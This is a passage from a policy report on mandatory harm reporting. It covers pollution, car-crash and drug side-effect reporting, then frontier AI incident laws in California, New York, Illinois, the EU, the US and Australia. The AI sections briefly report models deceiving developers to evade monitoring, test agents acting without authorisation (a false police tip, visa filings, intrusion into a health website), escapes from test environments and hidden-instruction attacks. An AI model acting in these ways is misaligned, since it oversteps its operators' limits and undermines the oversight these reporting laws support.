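Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the mid-1990s. Some evidence suggests that publicity was partly responsible. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the 436 companies it studied lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA released the first figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

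These studies show that investors cared about the figures and that managers probably noticed. They cannot show how much cleaner the air became, because Konar and Cohen measured the later reductions with the same self-reported data. Every plant in the covered industries had to start reporting at once, so there was no comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some emissions anyway.

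The thresholds account for part of the decline. A plant that cuts its use of a cleaning solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report its releases of that solvent, so they disappear from the inventory entirely. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

Changes in accounting also explain some of the reported changes in toxic releases. For *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?*, Natan and Miller (1998) asked plants about their largest reported changes. Many had changed how they estimated or classified their waste rather than how they ran the plant.

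Comparisons with independent monitors also suggest that self-reported emissions can be inaccurate. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared trends in reported air emissions with concentrations at EPA monitoring stations. Large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops in measured concentrations. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were guessing or deliberately misreporting.

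A monitor also picks up traffic and other sources that do not report, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular factory misreported. Measurements close to the source are more convincing. In 2000, Ryerson and colleagues flew instruments through the plumes of petrochemical plants around Houston. They inferred ethylene and propylene emissions at least ten times the reported amounts. The reported amounts came from a separate inventory of air emissions, but companies had calculated them in much the same way.

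Part of the reported fall in toxic releases was probably real, since even Bennear's highest estimate explains less than half of the Massachusetts decline. But the published totals very likely overstate the fall, and nobody can say by how much without measurements that the law never required.

### Which crashes companies must report

Crashes were simpler for American car-safety officials to count. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in certain conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance steers and controls speed, but a human must watch the road throughout.

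NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. A crash counts if the system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company's deadline for reporting the crash depends on the harm and the kind of system.

| Deadline | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death; anyone taken to hospital; pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck; airbag deployed; vehicle towed away | The same, except for towing |
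| 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage; cheaper ones if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | None |

The company describes the vehicle, the scene and the events on a web form. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, so the company cannot wait until it has verified the facts. NHTSA can fine it up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency publishes the data every month.

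The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, says NHTSA will keep the current requirements for now and plans to make them a permanent regulation. NHTSA also had to ask the White House budget office to reinstate its approval for collecting the data, because companies do not have to respond without that approval.

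The 2025 amendment reduced the work of complying with the order. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes, so they needed staff on call at weekends, even though investigators often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) adds that most companies phone or write to the agency about a particularly bad crash anyway. The agency now expects 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. It estimates that these will take 19,208 hours of staff time, down from 31,319, at a total cost of roughly $2.4 million.

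Two of the cuts to reporting requirements make the data harder to interpret. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a missing report could mean that there were no crashes or that the company forgot to file. They also usually no longer have to report a crash in which another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage. The number of reported minor crashes would therefore have fallen in summer 2025 even if every car had driven as before.

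### Duplicate reports and trivial crashes

Before the amendment, several companies often reported the same crash, because the firm that wrote the software and the firm that ran the fleet both had to file. NHTSA found that the extra reports rarely helped investigators and sometimes confused them. Now one report is enough, unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that duplicates can still inflate the counts. The agency gives each crash an identifier so readers can match reports, but the identifier may be wrong or missing if a company enters the vehicle's number incorrectly.

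The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, had to clean up these data before using them. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers removed hundreds of redundant records from the reports for 2021 to 2024. They then removed incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or there was no actual crash.

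That left 736 crashes. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. These were 89 crashes involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Under the rules at the time, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash.

### Why the company with more crashes may be safer

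Waymo has by far the highest counts, but these do not show whether its vehicles are more dangerous than other companies', because the order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 64 happened without a human driver, over about 50 million driverless miles.

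Suppose a second company, invented for this example, had 10 crashes in 2 million miles.

| Company | Crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | 50 million | 1.28 |
| Second company | 10 | 2 million | 5.00 |

Waymo had more than six times as many crashes as the second company, but the second company's crash rate is almost four times as high. If the second company had filed the same ten crash reports after driving 20 million miles, its rate would be 0.5 crashes per million miles and it would be the safer of the two.

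The numerator also has to match the denominator. Dividing all 89 of Waymo's crashes by its 50 million driverless miles would give 1.78 crashes per million miles, which is too high because 25 of the crashes happened on trips with a person supervising.

IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of people driving in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 crashes per million miles. Drivers leave around half of all crashes unreported, so their true rate is probably higher. But the 68% figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported.

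A rough calculation for Tesla shows how much this filtering matters. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin over an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. This is nearly 14 times Waymo's rate, but it includes every crash Tesla had to report, however minor. If 22% were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, there would be about three such crashes, or just under 4 per million miles. That is close to the human rate and three times Waymo's, but with so few crashes, chance could account for much of the difference from Waymo.

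### The case for and against requiring mileage

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a programme for calculating rates, so the missing mileage matters less. An investigator who reads that several cars of one model have driven into parked fire engines can open an inquiry without knowing how many miles the cars covered. The agency says reports on Level 2 systems have already informed numerous investigations.

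This is a fair defence of the original design, but a weak argument against adding a field for mileage. Robotaxi operators know how far their cars travel, and Waymo regularly publishes its total, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Virginia's transport department, VDOT, said in its comments on the federal order that California already requires mileage as well as incident reports. Mileage may be harder to get for Level 2 systems in privately owned cars, because some cars send little data back to the manufacturer.

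Several bills in Congress would require companies to report mileage. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the SELF DRIVE Act would replace the order with a national database and require quarterly reports of the miles driven with the automation on, for at least five years. The AV Safety Data Act would also break the miles down by model, software version, road type and location, according to Congress.wiki.

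Neither bill looked close to passing in June, when *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reviewed the legislation. The House committee responsible for the SELF DRIVE Act had not reached a bipartisan agreement on it. Another committee had voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the existing incident reports for automated lorries and buses a firmer legal basis and commission a study of whether the current requirements are adequate.

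### Redacted explanations

Mileage would still not show who caused a crash. Readers need the written narrative for that, and it is one of three fields that a company can claim as confidential. The other two are the version of the automation and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Once a company files a proper request, NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel has ruled on the request.

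Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every crash narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives, which showed that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a remote operator was driving in at least two of them. The redactions had therefore probably made Tesla's software look worse than it was.

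Other redactions hide more serious matters. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla had stopped in a live traffic lane with driver assistance switched on. Tesla redacted the reasons. The full reports are available to regulators but not to other drivers or to researchers looking for a pattern.

Even complete narratives would describe only the crashes that companies know about. Robotaxis transmit detailed data almost immediately, but a manufacturer of privately owned cars with Level 2 systems may learn of a crash weeks later from a customer, or never. NHTSA warns that a company with better data collection may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

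### The side effects that nobody reports

Drug regulators have had this problem for decades. American drug companies must report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reporting is generally voluntary for doctors and patients, although doctors must report certain reactions to vaccines.

A company has 15 days to report a reaction that isn't on the drug's label and is serious, such as one that kills a patient or puts them in hospital, even if it doubts that the drug caused it. It must report other reactions every quarter for the first three years after the drug's approval and every year after that. The company files an electronic form about the patient, the drug and the reaction, and the FDA publishes the data without names in a database that it has updated daily since August 2025. These duties have no expiry date, and if a company doesn't report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's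 approval or go to court.

The 15 days begin when the company receives the information. The manufacturer's strict duty to report therefore depends on someone else choosing to report first, usually a busy doctor who may not suspect the drug.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) gives the best-known estimate of how many side effects go unreported. It covers 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for side effects more thoroughly, such as by checking patients' records, and then counted how many had reached the reporting system. The median study found that 94% of side effects had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

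Even serious drug reactions mostly went unreported. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions were not reported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions, the median was also 95%. The studies are old and used a variety of methods, so the exact figures may not apply today, but reporting would have to improve enormously to be close to complete.

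Multiplying the number of reports to correct for underreporting gives a wide range of estimates. If 94% of reactions go unreported, each report stands for about 17 reactions, but at 82% it stands for fewer than 6, and at 98% for 50. A regulator with 100 reports could estimate anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

The share of side effects that people report can also change suddenly. New Zealand's authorities had received 14 reports about a thyroid tablet in 30 years. The manufacturer then changed the tablet's inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. Amid heavy media coverage, the authorities received more than 1,400 reports in the next 18 months (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*).

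### What a reporting ratio can detect

Regulators can still learn something from such patchy data by comparing reports with each other. Suppose a database contains these figures for drug X.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver injuries make up 4% of the reports about drug X and 1% of the reports about other drugs. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4.

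Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed treating a combination of drug and reaction as a signal, meaning something to investigate, if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it. They tried this on British reports about 15 new drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were side effects doctors already knew about, which shows that the method finds real ones. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying diseases, and 17% needed further investigation.

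The ratio can stay accurate even when many reports are missing. If doctors report all reactions to drug X half as often as reactions to other drugs, X has 20 liver reports out of 500, which is still 4%. The ratio becomes misleading when doctors report one combination of drug and reaction at a different rate, for example if a newspaper story about X and liver damage prompts them to report those cases in particular.

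But the ratio cannot give the incidence, the share of patients who suffer the reaction, because the table doesn't show how many people took drug X or how many liver injuries went unreported. If 94% of the injuries went unreported, there were about 667 in total. That would be one in 150 if 100,000 patients took the drug, and one in 15,000 if ten million did. A doctor might reasonably stop prescribing the drug at the first rate but not at the second.

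The ratio doesn't reliably track changes in harm either. If publicity about headaches produced another 1,000 reports about drug X, liver injuries would fall from 4% to 2% of its reports and the ratio would fall from 4 to 2, even though the number of patients with liver injuries hadn't changed.

### Which design features to copy

A periodic report should include a denominator from the same company, for the same product and period as the count. European drug rules already require manufacturers to include sales volumes and an estimate of how many people took the medicine in their regular safety reports. The report should also break down miles or users by setting, because an overall rate can conceal large differences. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, so its overall result depends partly on where it sends its cars.

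If a company estimates a figure, it should state the method and recalculate the previous year's figure whenever the method changes. The Toxics Release Inventory has codes for methods, but they don't show how much of a reported reduction came from a change in method. Regulators should also measure a sample themselves. In the Houston case, a few flights revealed an error that had gone unnoticed through years of reports.

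If a company must report only the harms it learns about, it has a reason to learn less, and this applies to figures on AI misuse too. The crash order partly avoids this problem by counting information from any source, including the press, but it does not require a company to look for anything. A rule should therefore set a minimum standard of monitoring, and the regulator should penalise late or false reports but never a high count in itself. The regulator should also commission occasional searches, like those Hazell and Shakir reviewed, to find out how many cases go unreported.

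Reports of individual events are still useful alongside the periodic figures because they help to spot new kinds of harm quickly. Large companies can evidently meet the five-day and 15-day deadlines. The regulator needs the full narrative to judge the cause, and it should publish as much of the narrative as possible. A company that wants part of the text withheld should have to justify this within a fixed time, after which that part becomes public unless the regulator agrees to withhold it.

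Companies should also file a report when they have nothing to declare, which takes minutes and requires a named person to confirm this. When a regulator changes a reporting threshold, as NHTSA did in 2025, it should have companies count under both the old and new rules for a year, so that readers do not mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in harm.

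## What frontier AI laws require developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted reporting laws for frontier developers. These laws resemble the American crash order more than the Toxics Release Inventory, because developers must report individual incidents but not the total harm their models did in a year. The American laws also define an incident so narrowly that a chatbot could harm many people without its developer having to report anything.

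### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

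A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include details such as the model's languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must separately publish a framework for managing those risks and review it every year.

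Large developers have one duty that resembles periodic reporting: they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential. They cover possible harms, and the law doesn't require them to include any particular figures, so officials cannot add them up or use them to compare companies.

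Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The state's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require developers to report how many people were hurt or how much money was lost.

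From January 2027, the office must also write an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report could well include a count of incidents, which would be the closest SB 53 comes to a periodic figure for harm. But the state would compile the count, readers could not tell which company was responsible for which incident, and there would be no usage figures for calculating a rate.

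### How the definition excludes widespread harm

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

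A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

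Suppose swindlers use one chatbot to take $3,000 each from 500,000 people in a year. The total is $1.5 billion, but each fraud is separate and far below the threshold, so the developer could know about all of them without having to report any. Even a single fraud of $1.5 billion would probably not count, because the swindlers would be directing the chatbot.

A user's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is probably not reportable either. The death doesn't result from stolen weights or a catastrophe, and a court would have to read the undefined phrase "loss of control" very broadly to cover it. New York has separate chatbot laws for that kind of harm.

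The narrow definition was deliberate. In its reasons for the law, the California Legislature mentions *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote for the state's governor. That report supports adverse-event reporting, provided that the regulator clearly defines which events are reportable and the government pays for the capacity to read the reports. A narrow definition makes both easier. A broad one can bring in many reports of trivial events, as the early crash order did.

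Periodic indicators largely avoid this problem. A developer that reports how many accounts it closed for fraud gives the regulator one figure to review, whether it closed 40 accounts or 40,000. A legislature could therefore keep a high threshold for individual incident reports and collect totals for smaller harms. SB 53 sets a high threshold for incident reports but does not require developers to report these totals.

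California also had no agreed definition of an AI "incident" to borrow. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025, and its own definition included both real-world harm and near misses. That definition would cover the fraud and the suicide, as well as many events that hurt nobody. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model every year, but this review does not cover the definition of an incident.

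### New York's shorter deadline and wider powers

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it, bringing it closer to California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the amended text, which defines a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

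The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation. But the deadline makes little difference when the company is slow to notice the incident. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September.

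Large developers must also register. The Paypers (2026) reports that the state has opened an online portal for this, and that a new office called DIGIT will oversee the law. Companies must renew their registration statement at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes no information about harm.

Two less noticeable clauses matter more for impact indicators. The first makes large developers share the cost of running the office, which partly meets the California report's funding condition. The second lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency" in line with the law's purpose. New York might therefore be able to require a periodic indicator by regulation, without a new act. A developer would very likely object that a quarterly fraud figure has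 little to do with the law's purpose of preventing catastrophes. The office would have a stronger case for requiring figures on unauthorised actions by AI agents.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois' SB 315 also applies from January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* follows California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are at risk, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). They must also send the agency regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use.

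The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one, and that the Illinois law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the published result as a "high-level summary", while Wilson Sonsini describes it as a redacted copy.

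These auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law and managed its risks. They won't check harm figures, because the developer doesn't have to produce any. If a legislature later required a harm indicator, Illinois would already have auditors who knew the companies and had access to them, which would save much of the initial cost of assurance.

Wilson Sonsini also points out that Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. European financial supervisors wanted the same for investors' statements. A machine-readable format is less useful for the risk summaries because they are written in prose, which software can collect from every company but can't rank by harm.

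### The European Union's broader definition

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

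A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One victim can be enough, so the suicide in the earlier example would count if the chatbot had contributed to it, and the loss of someone's savings might count too.

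The details are in a Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises its deadlines. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the people affected, the model's part in the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than California's form requires.

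Signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The American crash order does not require this. SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they identify incidents, so a company could describe a weak method and follow it.

The Code also covers a somewhat different set of risks from SB 53. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists harmful manipulation among the Code's risks, and SB 53 leaves it out. Signatories must assess and manage this risk, but they don't have to report how many people their models manipulated.

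### The duties side by side

The table below compares the rules on incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Modelled on California's rule | Systemic-risk models; presumed over 10²⁵ operations |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
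| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| Publication | Annual state summary from 2027 | Annual state summary from 2028 | Periodic state summary | No routine publication |

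California can fine a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and far below the maximum under the crash order. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents in California and New York, but they face no fine under these laws if they fail to.

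The next table lists all the main documents that the four laws require, and marks whether each is a periodic quantity of harm.

| Document | Where | When due | Periodic quantity of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All four | Kept up to date; reviewed yearly in California and New York | No: describes safeguards |
| Transparency or model report | All four | With each new model; updated in the EU | No: describes the model and its risks |
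| Summary of risk from internal use | Three states | Every three months or on another schedule | No: periodic, but about risk |
| Registration or disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | From 2027; renewed every two years in New York | No: identifies the company |
| Independent audit | Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | No: checks compliance |
| Incident report | All four | After an incident | No: one case at a time |
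| State's summary of incidents | Three states | Yearly in California and New York | **Partly: may count incidents, but companies don't file it** |

None of these laws therefore requires developers to report the amount of harm at regular intervals. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that the Illinois summary will be aggregated in the same way as California's. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption in its technical file, but not to publish the figure every year.

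If no event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, the state summaries may list zero incidents every year, even when AI causes a lot of smaller-scale harm.

### Washington's reporting demand

The United States has no general federal reporting duty for frontier AI developers. Channel NewsAsia reported in September 2026 that a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there has been no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

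In October, President Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, a name that uses his administration's preferred term for AI. It soon declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not specify how compliance would be monitored or what the sanctions would be.

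So far, the demand appears to have only political force. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's members discussed no new laws or rules when they adopted its charter on 15 October. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies can warn officials of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 17 October the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, said that companies were responsible for what their products did, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes mandatory reporting as still under consideration. A developer would be unwise to ignore officials with this much influence over it, but a court probably could not fine it for ignoring the demand, which has not been enacted as a rule.

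On 16 October 2026, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published more precise definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and, in doing so, compromises limits or oversight imposed by its operator. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

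This definition covers much that SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic's test model once filed incomplete visa applications on a live government website. California's law probably didn't apply because nobody was hurt, but Hoefer thinks the event looks a lot like a control incident. However, the definition excludes misuse, so it wouldn't count fraud committed with a chatbot either. If a criminal tricks an agent with hidden instructions, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed.

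The practices are voluntary, and companies are to set their own severity criteria, with common severity scores left for future work. If one developer counted every blocked attempt to leave a test environment and another counted only successful ones, their totals would be hard to compare. Officials may settle some of these questions soon. According to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. The task force's 120 days, counted from the adoption of its charter, end in mid-February 2027.

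### Bills in Congress and the fate of state laws

One of several bills before Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, Channel NewsAsia reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a suggestion to make reports compulsory for grave events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Both proposals would add event reports, but the number of voluntary reports would depend as much on each company's willingness to report as on its failures.

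The FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, could change the law most. It covers transparency, independent evaluation and serious incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the bill would override state law on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would displace. States could still apply general laws, regulate deployers and protect minors.

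The post, which opposes parts of the bill, identifies a flaw in the draft. The ban on state rules does not depend on the federal rules remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency duties, states would still be unable to enforce their own, and developers might not have to report to anyone. A one-sentence amendment would fix this.

The Justice Department could also challenge the state laws in court. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that a task force announced in November will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits concerning AI and absorb a unit created in January 2026. President Trump had ordered that unit's creation to challenge state AI laws. The department's memorandum also mentions pursuing foreign misuse and fraud, so the new task force alone does not show that a case against California is imminent.

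All three states let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that officials have designated as equivalent or stricter, though New York still requires a copy of each report. The October practices could not easily serve as such a standard, because they are voluntary and define incidents differently.

### Australia's plans

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would introduce laws for frontier developers operating in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls, independent evaluation, published safety frameworks and rapid notification of incidents. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties".

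The government acted after OpenAI agents got into a public health website, and it considered the company's disclosure inadequate. The official review of the incident recommended considering mandatory reports, with deadlines, on misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. The government has accepted this recommendation but has not yet defined an incident or said how quickly a company must report one, which companies the law will cover or when it will take effect.

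The bill has not been drafted, so Australia could still include a requirement for periodic figures. Nothing in the announcement suggests that it intends to, and a bill written in response to one embarrassing intrusion is likely to focus on future intrusions.

### Secrecy, candour and overlapping rules

Developers are reasonably concerned that reporting could expose trade secrets and weaken security. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape, and a detailed risk assessment could show a rival how a model works. To address this, the state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests and let companies redact what they publish. In California and New York, a company that redacts information must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years.

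These protections make sense for narrative reports, but they leave the public with very little information. There is less reason to keep periodic totals secret. Publishing the number of accounts a company closed for fraud last quarter would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. Usage figures are more commercially sensitive, so a regulator might publish them in broad bands or after a delay.

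The fear of lawsuits is especially strong with incident reports because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report records what engineers knew and when. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests but gives the company no immunity, and officials may pass them to other agencies. Australia's review recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. These protections would probably encourage fuller reports, but they should not cover the underlying conduct, or a company could escape the consequences of its own negligence by reporting it.

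State rules conflict less than their number suggests, although companies complain about conflicts between them. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident, so a developer that reports to all three within 72 hours meets every usual deadline. It has to fill in several forms, but no state forbids it to report an incident that another state requires it to report. The conflict would grow if states began to require harm indicators with different calculation rules. A company might then have to publish three fraud rates for one product, and readers would have trouble deciding which to believe. That is a good reason for Congress to adopt a common method, but hardly a reason to have no figures until it does.

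### Can the government compel a company to report harm?

The US First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Whether the government can require a statement depends largely on its content. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make a lawyer state in his advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs, because this was factual and uncontroversial information about his own services. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled that California probably could not make pregnancy centres opposed to abortion display notices about state-funded abortions.

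Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are closer to AI reporting. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess in writing whether their services exposed children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the state on request. The court kept this requirement blocked because the requirement forced companies to give opinions on a contested subject. It rejected the argument that the First Amendment didn't apply to reports sent only to officials.

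*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report regularly on how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. The court found that these requirements were probably unconstitutional, and in February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce them.

A challenge to SB 53 could rely on the first case, since the quarterly summaries of internal risk also require companies to give officials their opinions about danger. California could answer that assessing whether a model might help someone build a weapon is very different from judging which lawful articles and videos are bad for children. California's argument seems better, but a court that defined the issue broadly might reject it. Incident reports should be less open to challenge because they mostly state facts about the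 company's own product.

The second case shows that a reporting rule is not legally safe just because it requires numbers. Before X could count posts as required, it had to sort them into politically disputed categories. An AI indicator such as "responses containing misinformation" would have the same problem. Reporting kilowatt-hours would avoid it, and reporting accounts closed for fraud probably would too, if the rule used an ordinary legal definition of fraud.

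California's climate laws may better show how courts will treat measured quantities. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires them to describe their financial risks from climate change. Business groups challenged both. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the risk law while it considered the appeal, but did not suspend the emissions law. This interim order settles little, but it suggests that an AI reporting rule would be more likely to survive in court if it required counts of defined events and left out companies' opinions about what those events mean.

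## Energy, water and emissions

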